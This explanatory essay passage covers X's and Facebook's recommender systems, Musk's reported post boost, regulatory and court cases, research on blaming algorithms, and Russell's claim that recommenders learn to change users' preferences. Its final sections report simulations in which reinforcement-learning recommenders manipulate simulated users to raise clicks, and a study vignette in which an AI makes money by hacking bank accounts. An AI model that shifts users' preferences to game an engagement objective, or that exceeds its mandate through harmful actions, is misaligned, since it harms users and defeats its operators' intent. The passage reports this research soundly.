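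1. The algorithmic feed shows a user posts by conservative activists they don't follow.
2. The user follows some of them.
3. The chronological feed shows posts from everyone the user follows, so the activists' posts keep arriving after the user turns the algorithm off.

The data on follows support this. People whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. By the end of the study, their chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

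The table fits this explanation too, since seven weeks on the algorithmic feed brought people close to the opinions of its long-term users. But nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, so the claim that the effect lasts depends on comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual in ways that made them react more strongly. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

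Their explanation may also account for a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either, though many people took the result as evidence that ranking has little political influence. If years of ranked feeds had already shaped whom people followed and what they believed, a few months without ranking might not undo that.

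Experiments in which people leave Facebook fit this idea, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In one from 2018, deactivating Facebook reduced users' political polarization. But the platforms may also differ. X's feed favored one side, whereas a feed that promoted both sides might push some users left and others right, with little effect on the average. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who weren't used to it.

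Null results from existing users are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The same problem affects the counterfactual-bot study of YouTube.

### The order to promote Musk's posts

In an article on the results for Bocconi University, Andrea Costa wrote that "the most powerful political actor in the room" may be an algorithm. The line above the article attributes the change to "Elon Musk's feed". The experiment can't show which description is right, because it compared two whole feeds, so the measured difference would include the effect of any instructions from Musk.

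Musk gave at least one such instruction five months before the experiment, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a report based on interviews and internal documents. In February 2023 his post about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views, while President Joe Biden's got nearly 29 million. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night, and about 80 people worked on the problem. His deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

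By the following afternoon, engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. They also exempted him from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Employees called the boost a "power user multiplier", although Musk was the only user who had it. In the scoring formula, the boost is an extra number that depends on who wrote the post, separate from the predictions and the weights on actions. A post that would have scored 0.33 could score 330.

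Musk may have had a legitimate complaint at first. Some engineers estimated that his posts were appearing about half as often as they should have, given how well they usually did. Others thought many people had simply blocked or muted him. A fault in the software would have justified a repair, but not a boost that put his posts above everyone else's.

Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023), but Twitter data are consistent with Platformer's account. HuffPost reported that traffic to his tweets rose by nearly 740% after the alleged change. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected at Queensland University of Technology that are also consistent with that account. The timing of the increase fits the alleged change, but doesn't prove that the change caused it.

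Platformer wrote within days that engineers had lowered the factor but kept a boost in place. It's unclear whether any boost remained in July, when the experiment began. A temporary boost could still have a lasting effect if it persuaded people to follow Musk. He had nearly 129 million followers in February 2023 and 241.5 million by October 2026, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). With that many, he can now reach a huge audience without special treatment.

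Musk's preferences can't explain all of the rightward tilt. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test that Twitter's staff and academics ran on about 2 million users before he bought the company. The ranked feed already favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though the test found no such boost for extreme groups. Other possible causes include the trained model, the weights, and the way people reacted to right-leaning posts.

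### What the published code leaves out

X's code should help to separate these influences, but much of what matters is missing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted by Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts and included measurements that favored Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the 2026 version, he argues, Musk no longer needs to have his views written into the code, because the trained model has learned to show posts that get many reactions, and right-wing populists get many reactions through insults and outrage.

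If Wiedemann is correct, the trained model contributes to the tilt without anyone having set it to favor the political right. But his argument is about what such a model would learn, and he doesn't report testing the model itself.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most thorough reading of the code so far. It examines the roughly 615,000 lines that X had published by its 2025 update, working backward from the finished feed to find what produced each decision. It identifies 13 places where the live feed depends on something X hadn't released, such as a model, a list or a setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

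One rule in X's published code lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, multiplying it by 0.75 by default. X can use a different value on the live platform without changing the published code. A boost for one account could be hidden in the same way, so its absence from the public code wouldn't prove that X had removed it. The release also contained 2023 code that the newer feed no longer uses, so a reader could easily mistake an abandoned rule for a current one.

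### Inquiries in 2026

Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can demand information that outsiders can't get, including an explanation of how X's recommender works. Since December 2023, the European Commission has been investigating how X manages the recommender's risks. It extended the inquiry in January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Decoder reports that the inquiry now covers X's move to a recommender based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently announced no finding on the recommender.

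A parallel EU investigation concerns the Grok chatbot, which users prompted to make sexualized images of real people, including children. That investigation was also unresolved on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not over ranking. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that X is still challenging the fine in court and that the US government applied in September to support X's challenge.

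French prosecutors have gone further in naming people. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes an inquiry into alleged "abuse of algorithms" and fraudulent data. Prosecutors later widened it to include Grok's sexual images, and in May they asked judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Musk has denied the original accusations and called the case politically motivated. The case is still under investigation, and neither the French nor the EU inquiry has established that he ordered a political tilt in the feed.

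### An experiment that could separate the causes

The Nature experiment measured the combined effect of the trained model, the weights, any special rules and the accounts people chose to follow. To separate them, X or a regulator with its cooperation could randomly assign chronological users to several feeds:

| Feed | Compare with | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Followed accounts, newest first | – | – |
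| B. Posts from all accounts, ranked by past likes, replies and so on, using X's weights | A | Adding unfollowed accounts and ranking by popularity |
| C. The same posts and weights, with the trained model's predictions in place of past counts | B | The trained model |
| D. Feed C with different weights | C | The weights |
| E. Feed C with X's special rules and boosts | C | Instructions from Musk and his staff |

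Half the people on each feed would see posts from accounts they newly followed, as usual, while new follows wouldn't affect what the other half saw. Comparing the halves would show how much of the effect depends on users' own follows. Everyone could then spend several weeks on feed A to test directly whether changes in opinion last.

Such an experiment would need about 6,300 people on each feed to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 in each of the two groups that started on the chronological feed. Like the companies' own A/B tests, the experiment would also miss effects on the rest of the platform, such as any followers Musk had already gained from his boosts.

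Outsiders can do some of this without X's help. In one experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. A similar extension could hide Musk's posts from a random half of users. But it could only work with posts X had already sent, so it couldn't show what the trained model would have chosen without special rules.

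Automated accounts can isolate the effect of follows on a feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used accounts that never liked or replied to anything, so reactions to posts couldn't influence their feeds. Half of them followed the people Twitter suggested. But automated accounts can only show what a feed displays, not how it affects people's opinions.

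## How naming the algorithm moves blame: experiments and a jury trial

"The algorithm did it" is a claim about causes, but it may also affect how much people blame the company that runs the algorithm. Philosophers have described how people use technology to avoid responsibility for decisions, and psychologists have tested whether people assign blame differently when an AI is involved. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury judged the conduct of two platforms in a case where software couldn't be a defendant.

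### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare one way of avoiding responsibility to money laundering. Criminals mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's income so that nobody asks where the cash came from. Someone who launders agency mixes their own decision with the work of a committee, a market or software so that nobody asks for their reasons.

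The idea assumes that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty in that area, her actions are a key part of why it happened, and she could deliberate and had access to the relevant facts. On this view, others may then fairly ask her to explain what she did and why.

The main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it herself, but to avoid her colleagues' anger, she gives the decision to a committee she knows will abolish it. When people complain, she says the committee decided.

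The philosophers also apply their definition to Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that advertisers could target a category called "Jew hater", which software had compiled from users' profiles. The system showed the reporters a message that the category's 2,200 or so members were too few for an effective advertisement, and suggested other categories to add. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, responded that "we never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

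| Condition | The department chair | Facebook's advertising system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Someone is morally responsible for an area | The chair controls the curriculum | Facebook controls advertising on its platform |
| 2. They give something else a causal role in it | She appoints a committee | It lets software build and suggest categories |
| 3. They present that thing as neutral, reliable or relevant | She implies that the committee will weigh the evidence | It offers the categories as suitable for advertisers |
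| 4. This obscures how much they caused | The committee seems to have decided | The software seems to have produced the categories |
| 5. They therefore fail to account for the result | She explains the committee but not her plan | It says what it didn't intend but not why so few people checked |

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the chair appointed the committee because she believed in democratic government, she would owe her colleagues an explanation only for appointing it, even if she expected the committee to agree with her.

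To launder her agency, a manager has to give a computer a real part in the decision and present the computer as trustworthy, so that people examine it instead of her. If she makes the decision herself and then says the computer made it, she is only denying responsibility.

Facebook is a less certain case than the chair. ProPublica named Facebook, and the company promised to address the problem, so the software didn't stop people from demanding an explanation. Rubel and colleagues reply that the promise shows the problem was within Facebook's control, and that Sandberg still didn't explain why the company ran the system with so little oversight. They argue convincingly that her explanation was inadequate, but less convincingly that automation had hidden Facebook's role.

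Rubel and colleagues count one of Uber's practices as laundering but not another. The company's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal. These reminders, which they don't count, may be manipulative, but Uber has openly said that it uses them to keep people driving. The app also predicts when high demand will raise fares. If enough drivers respond, the higher fares disappear, and drivers who came for them feel tricked. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count the fare predictions as laundering because Uber designed the pricing system and then attributed its results to the market.

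The definition also applies to the claim that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such systems can create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but no person had enough control over it to be responsible. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but they point out that a company can launder its agency by claiming one, because the claim draws attention to what the machine did and away from the company's decision to release it without enough testing.

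Facebook's 2018 ranking change partly fits the definition. The company called its point totals "meaningful social interactions", which gave a formula's output a morally attractive name, as in the third condition. But Mark Zuckerberg announced the change himself, so the public knew Facebook had made it. Outsiders couldn't ask why the company had rejected particular fixes until they saw the leaked documents.

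### Nick Clegg's defense of Facebook

In 2021, Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded to the company's critics in an essay titled *You and the Algorithm*. He objected to books and films that portray users as powerless victims of manipulative machines, and he wanted to put "people, not machines, more firmly in charge".

In the full text, which SmartCompany reprinted, Clegg compares a Facebook feed to a dinner that a couple makes together. One person chooses the ingredients at the supermarket and the other decides what to cook with them. In his comparison, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and Facebook's ranking orders the resulting posts. He concludes that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror" instead of believing that machines have manipulated us.

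Clegg warns against crediting the algorithm with too much independent judgment and writes, "It is Facebook's decision makers who set the parameters of the algorithms themselves." He states who controls the ranking more clearly than many of Facebook's critics have. His essay is therefore a poor example of blaming the algorithm for a company's choices, though it moves some of the responsibility to users.

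The dinner comparison is weaker than the admission. Someone who buys pasta knows it may be for dinner, but a user who clicked the angry emoji in 2018 had no way to know that it counted as much as five likes. Clegg concedes that the couple understand what each contributes, while users have limited insight into the ranking. He proposed to fix this with more explanations and easier controls, including a simpler way to switch to a chronological feed. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* criticizes him for assuming that all users are rational people making informed decisions.

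Clegg also pointed out that polarizing material circulates on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, which don't rank posts. That's good evidence that such material can spread without a recommender. Ranking may still add to the spread, because a ranked feed can keep promoting a post to new readers, while a message reaches only the people in a conversation unless someone forwards it.

His claim that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content" is harder to defend. It may be true of what the designers wanted, but the essay doesn't mention that by 2019 Facebook's own researchers had reported that the ranking rewarded outrage.

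### Outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight main studies of how ordinary people assign blame. Most participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because of how it screened applications. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others that an algorithm had.

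In the central study, 770 people rated their outrage at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and that perception statistically explained the difference in outrage.

The first 240 participants hadn't shown a significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Adding people after such a result can produce false findings, but the researchers registered the extension in advance. They also found the effect in five more studies, where it ranged from 0.26 standard deviations in a large British sample to 0.80 in a small study of racial discrimination.

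People were less forgiving when they rated the company. In one study, 458 participants rated their outrage at its hiring practices before and after they learned about the discrimination:

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 |
| Human specialist | 11 | 60 |

Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but only because people had objected to the algorithm from the start, and the final ratings didn't differ significantly. In another study, participants compared two companies that had discriminated and judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 versus 60). Using an algorithm may therefore protect a company's reputation a little, but the evidence is mixed.

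The effect on legal liability was larger. The researchers told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Participants' average liability rating was 49 when an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 when a person had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. But the lawsuit required a prejudiced motive, and people can reasonably doubt that an algorithm has one. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so this result may not apply to negligence lawsuits.

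Outrage also depended on who had made the software. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' outrage averaged 5.52 when they learned nothing about the programmers. It rose to 5.83, about the same as for a human who discriminated, when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly. It fell to 4.96 when the programmers worked for a company that treated women well. Learning about the people behind an algorithm can therefore stop people from judging it more leniently than a human, although a general dislike of the sexist company may explain some of the change.

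Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a person and at an algorithm, so ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the leniency.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) reports similar leniency in an experiment on insurance prices. People thought it fairer to charge demographic groups different prices if an algorithm had set them. Using an algorithm didn't make them more tolerant of higher prices at busy times or lower prices for poorer customers. Prejudice is a less likely motive in those cases, so the results fit Bigman and colleagues' explanation.

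### Calling an AI an artist or a tool

Most of these experiments changed who made the decision, whereas headlines often describe the same event in different words. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested wording more directly. It discusses *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500. The Paris collective Obvious received all the money, and none went to the programmer whose code it had apparently adapted. Christie's told the press that an algorithm had created the work.

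In the experiment, some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist used. Others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The second description moved responsibility in three ways:

- The AI received more.
- The artist who used it received less.
- The technologist who had created the learning algorithm received more.

Epstein and colleagues reported test statistics without standardized effect sizes. A rough conversion gives shifts of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, in a sample of at least 320 people. Participants' awards and fines also shifted away from the artist and toward the technologist. The pattern held whether the artwork sold well or broke copyright law.

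Humanlike wording therefore shifted responsibility among people rather than simply reducing it. This makes the result hard to apply to social media, because Meta both builds and uses its recommender and would still be blamed if blame moved from the software's user to its developer. The wording could matter more inside the company, by moving blame from the executives who set the goals to the engineers who built the model.

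Bigman and colleagues also tested humanlike wording by telling some participants that the hiring algorithm formed its own tastes and opinions "just like a human", and others that it was a tool that computed information. The 737 participants attributed more prejudice to the humanlike version, but outrage was almost identical, at 51.8 and 52.1. The researchers suspect that humanlike descriptions also make people more trusting and forgiving, which could cancel the effect of the perceived prejudice.

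The two findings can both be right, since people may feel equally angry about a harm but disagree about who should answer for it. The experiments also changed more than the wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that when their AI artist was described in more human terms, it also acted more independently, so either difference could have changed how people assigned responsibility.

### Whether blaming the machine spares people

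Some evidence suggests that people can blame software and still blame its makers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked 1,153 Americans across three studies to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame an AI system, its developer and the organization using it each deserved. In one study, the system rejected a job applicant. In the other two, it gave an emergency patient low priority, and in some versions the patient died.

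The researchers varied the reason the system gave for its decision. A discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the organization, but barely changed blame for the AI. The patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Blame for the AI depended far more on whether participants thought a machine could deserve blame.

Lima and colleagues conclude that blaming the AI didn't shift blame away from the developer. Participants who emphasized the machine's role when explaining their ratings blamed the AI 1.8 points more than others did, and also blamed the developer 0.3 points more. But in the researchers' combined analysis of the three studies, people who didn't mention the developer or the organization in their explanations blamed the machine more and the humans somewhat less, which is partial evidence against that conclusion.

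Neither pattern settles whether naming an AI causes people to excuse its makers, because participants wrote the explanations themselves. The researchers also tried to make the system seem more autonomous by telling some people that it had learned without explicit rules. This barely changed how autonomous it seemed, so they dropped the comparison.

Three later experiments also disagree about where blame goes:

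- In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and causality.
- *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that working with an AI can pull responsibility toward the human teammate, because people see the human as the only one with legitimate moral discretion.
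- *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* covers an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, with a sample of 1,802. British participants blamed people more for harmful writing if they had used a language model than if they had used none. Whether the model was personalized to its user made little difference to blame in most of the countries.

One possible explanation is that people blame an AI more when it seems freer to choose. The system that hacked bank accounts chose a harmful method that its user hadn't requested. In the team experiment, perceived autonomy helped explain how people divided responsibility, but beliefs about whether the AI had a mind didn't. Saying that an algorithm "decided" to spread hatred might therefore shift blame to it by making it seem autonomous. But Lima and colleagues tried to change such beliefs and failed, which suggests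 that a sentence can't easily change them.

Blame assigned to software also has to go somewhere when a court can't hold the software liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines this with mock jurors, who divided fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI, the user and the AI itself. They then divided it again with the AI removed. Suppose a juror begins with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. There are two obvious ways to reassign the AI's share:

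| Rule | Victim | Company | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Give the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |

One participant entered the exact figures in the first row, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". With those figures, in a case worth $1 million, the victim would bear about $20,000 more of the loss than under the second rule, and the company about $80,000 less. The difference can be much larger in American states where victims recover nothing once their share of the fault passes a set limit. The study suggests holding companies responsible for AI agents as they are for employees, so that they can't use a system's "autonomy" as a scapegoat.

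None of these experiments tested a recommender. They concern hiring, hospitals, art, insurance, language models and AI agents, where people can often identify one decision and one victim. A feed makes millions of small selections, and its users also contribute to the result. Researchers could test this case directly by giving people the same account of Facebook's 2018 ranking change under different headlines, one blaming "Facebook's algorithm" and another blaming "Facebook's managers", and then asking what the company owed the people it had harmed.

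### The K.G.M. verdict

A jury considered the platforms' conduct in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*. The plaintiff, a young Californian, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that the addiction damaged her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta's share would be $2.1 million, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

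K.G.M.'s lawyers emphasized design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications because of Section 230, the law that had protected Meta from the Rohingya refugees' claims. That law leaves more room for claims about what a company built than for claims about what others post. The judge told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen. People at the companies chose to build the design features, and a simple version of each could run without a trained model.

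This approach also made the companies' internal records important. Jurors saw Meta documents about attracting children before their teenage years and heard that the company had decided to allow filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, despite experts' warnings. California permits punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors must have concluded that the companies were worse than careless.

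Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s difficult family life explained her condition, and YouTube's lawyers disputed that she was addicted to YouTube. These arguments matter for judging how much harm the platforms did, but California law requires only that negligence be a substantial factor in an injury. Jurors could therefore accept that her family life had hurt her and still hold the companies liable.

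The verdict shows that jurors can assign responsibility for a harmful product without deciding whether its software acted as an agent. They divided 100% of the responsibility between the two companies, leaving none for "the algorithm". The verdict is evidence about only one person, though, and it doesn't show how she would have fared with a different app or separate the recommender's effects from those of the other features.

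Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the verdict punishes editorial choices under the name of product design. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll and autoplay that shows only videos of drying paint, and argues that nobody would become addicted to it. He concludes that the supposed harm comes from the content, which Section 230 and the First Amendment protect.

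Masnick is right that these features do little without appealing videos, and it's hard for jurors to disregard what a plaintiff watched. But the example shows only that content is necessary for the harm. Comparing the same videos in an app that plays them endlessly and in one that stops after each would test whether the design adds to it. His objection is more convincing for ranking, which the Ninth Circuit has treated as a form of publishing.

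### Other American cases

A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March 2026. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and the jury set civil penalties of $375 million under a consumer protection law. The deception claim depended partly on what Meta had told people, so the state had less need to show that a particular ranking or design feature had injured a particular child. New Mexico also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance, a claim for a judge to decide, and sought changes to the platforms.

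A group of states' case against Meta went to trial in August 2026. The states accuse Meta of designing features that keep young people using its platforms compulsively while telling the public the platforms are safe. They also say Meta collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Like the European Commission's case against TikTok, this one is about what the company knew and did about its own product.

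Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Masnick's objection is probably their strongest argument, because a court that accepted it could overturn the verdict without disputing the jury's findings about the companies' conduct.

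## Stuart Russell's argument that recommenders learn to change their users

A jury can assign responsibility for a feed without knowing what its trained model has learned, but researchers who worry about advanced AI want to know, because a model that learned by itself to manipulate people would be an early case of the problem they study. The best-known version of the claim that recommenders have learned to do this is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Zach Freitas-Groff quotes the passage and asks whether it's true in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021).

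Russell writes that social media companies typically design their recommenders to maximize clicks. He argues that a recommender can get more clicks if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it just shows people what they already like, because it can then supply items they will probably click on. He says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. He attributes these consequences to "a few lines of code" that had "a helping hand from some humans".

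The passage combines three claims:

- **Incentive:** a recommender can get more clicks by changing what users want than by serving what they want already.
- **Behavior:** recommenders on real platforms have learned to do this.
- **Harm:** the result was serious political damage.

A preference shift is a lasting change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender showed them. Russell's argument depends on such shifts occurring, whereas Yuval Noah Harari's argument about Myanmar depends only on software having identified which posts people reacted to.

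### An example with two items

Suppose a recommender shows a user either a neutral item or an extreme one in each round. Users click on the neutral item with probability 0.5 and the extreme item with probability 0.3. But each time they see the extreme item, they have a 0.4 chance of becoming fans, who click on extreme items with probability 0.9 from then on.

A recommender trained only on the next click compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never shows the extreme item. The comparison changes if later clicks count too. Suppose the recommender shows the extreme item once, then gives extreme items to fans and neutral items to everyone else. With n rounds to follow, the expected number of clicks is

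**0.3 + n × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.66n**

Showing the neutral item every time gives 0.5 + 0.5n.

| Rounds to follow | Neutral item every time | Extreme item once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

Showing the extreme item loses 0.2 clicks at first but gains 0.16 in every later round, so it increases total clicks if at least two rounds follow. The incentive therefore depends on how far ahead the training counts clicks, called the training horizon.

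With a long horizon, the recommender wouldn't stop after one attempt. The best plan over eleven rounds is to keep showing the extreme item to anyone who isn't yet a fan until only two rounds remain. This yields about 8.4 clicks and turns 99% of users into fans. (The example assumes that the recommender can tell who has become a fan. A real one would have to infer it from clicks.)

A recommender trained on the next click can also turn people into fans of the extreme item. Suppose people click on that item with probability 0.6 from the start. The recommender now shows it in every round, and nearly everyone becomes a fan. But this is a side effect, because the recommender would have shown the item even if it had converted nobody.

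*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turns this comparison into a definition. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. By this test, only the recommender with the long horizon tampers, even though both leave users in much the same state. Russell's argument is about tampering, but the difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether feeds make people more extreme.

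### Staff can supply a long horizon

Training a model only on the next click doesn't fully remove the incentive, because staff choose between versions of the model. Suppose there are two versions, both trained this way, and one happens to show every new user the extreme item once. In an eleven-round A/B test, that version gets 6.9 clicks per user against 5.5 for the other, so staff keep it, although nobody planned to create fans.

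If the test had lasted only two rounds, the version with the extreme item would have lost, 0.96 to 1. Most A/B tests are short, which limits this effect. But staff who keep whichever version has the most users still active after several months are selecting for long-term results, however the model itself was trained.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this kind of selection with a program in place of the staff. Many copies of a model learned in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In one test, the models played a game in which cooperating lowered a model's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Training counted only the current round's score. The models almost never learned to cooperate without selection, but they often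 did with selection among a large group.

The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection among 20 recommenders made their predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The program selected for accurate predictions, so this simulation is especially close to Russell's point about predictability. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders are less of a worry.

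Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each model between groups of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. On a platform, this would mean regularly reassigning users among the versions under test. The method worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

### Simulated users who can change

A company can also give the model itself a long horizon by using reinforcement learning. In this method, software takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. A number called the discount factor sets how much later rewards count, and at zero only the immediate reward counts. In the two-item example, with no fixed end, the extreme item becomes worth showing once the discount factor exceeds about 0.56.

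Kasirzadeh and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a recommender on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%, but the researchers did not program this rule into the recommender.

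For left-wing users, the recommender learned to begin with mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. The recommender used the rule on every user except the centrist. This differs from the usual picture of a rabbit hole because the recommender made users more extreme by showing them the other side. A researcher who saw only the middle of the sequence might mistake it for an attempt to broaden users' reading.

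*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared long and short horizons directly. Its simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed made convenient, and their choices were more predictable under some preferences than others. The table shows average total scores for the items that users chose.

| Recommender | Value under users' current preferences | Value under their original preferences |
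| --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would originally have considered worthless. Training it with a penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell slightly below that of the short-horizon recommender. A company could in principle accept the lower engagement, though it would have to estimate people's preferences from their behavior, which is much harder outside a simulation.

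The simulations support the incentive claim well. If users are changeable enough, standard learning methods can find ways to exploit that. But the researchers designed their simulated users to be changeable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. The simulations don't establish how easily real people change or whether a real recommender can detect it.

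### Reinforcement learning at Facebook and YouTube

Companies do use reinforcement learning on their users. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook began using it to decide whether to send some notifications. Facebook had been using the same kind of formula as for its feed, but the formula missed effects that appeared long after a notification went out. The new model estimated the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. The model was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification. Facebook retrained it every day on recipients' responses, and activity and "meaningful interactions" rose significantly.

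This model meets one condition of Russell's argument because it has a long horizon and its rewards come from engagement. But it can only send or drop a notification. It could perhaps get someone into the habit of opening Facebook more often, but it can't choose which political posts they see. A long horizon may even help users here, because extra notifications eventually lowered engagement in Facebook's year-long test. A model trained to maximize engagement over the whole year could therefore learn to send fewer.

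Facebook's engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Among other things, it tests whether the software's actions affect the user's later situation in ways that predict rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary prediction if nothing about the current situation helps to predict the next one. So where reinforcement learning does beat ordinary prediction, what the company shows people probably affects what they do later. But this doesn't prove that their preferences changed, because someone who discovers a new channel may return to it every day without wanting anything different from before.

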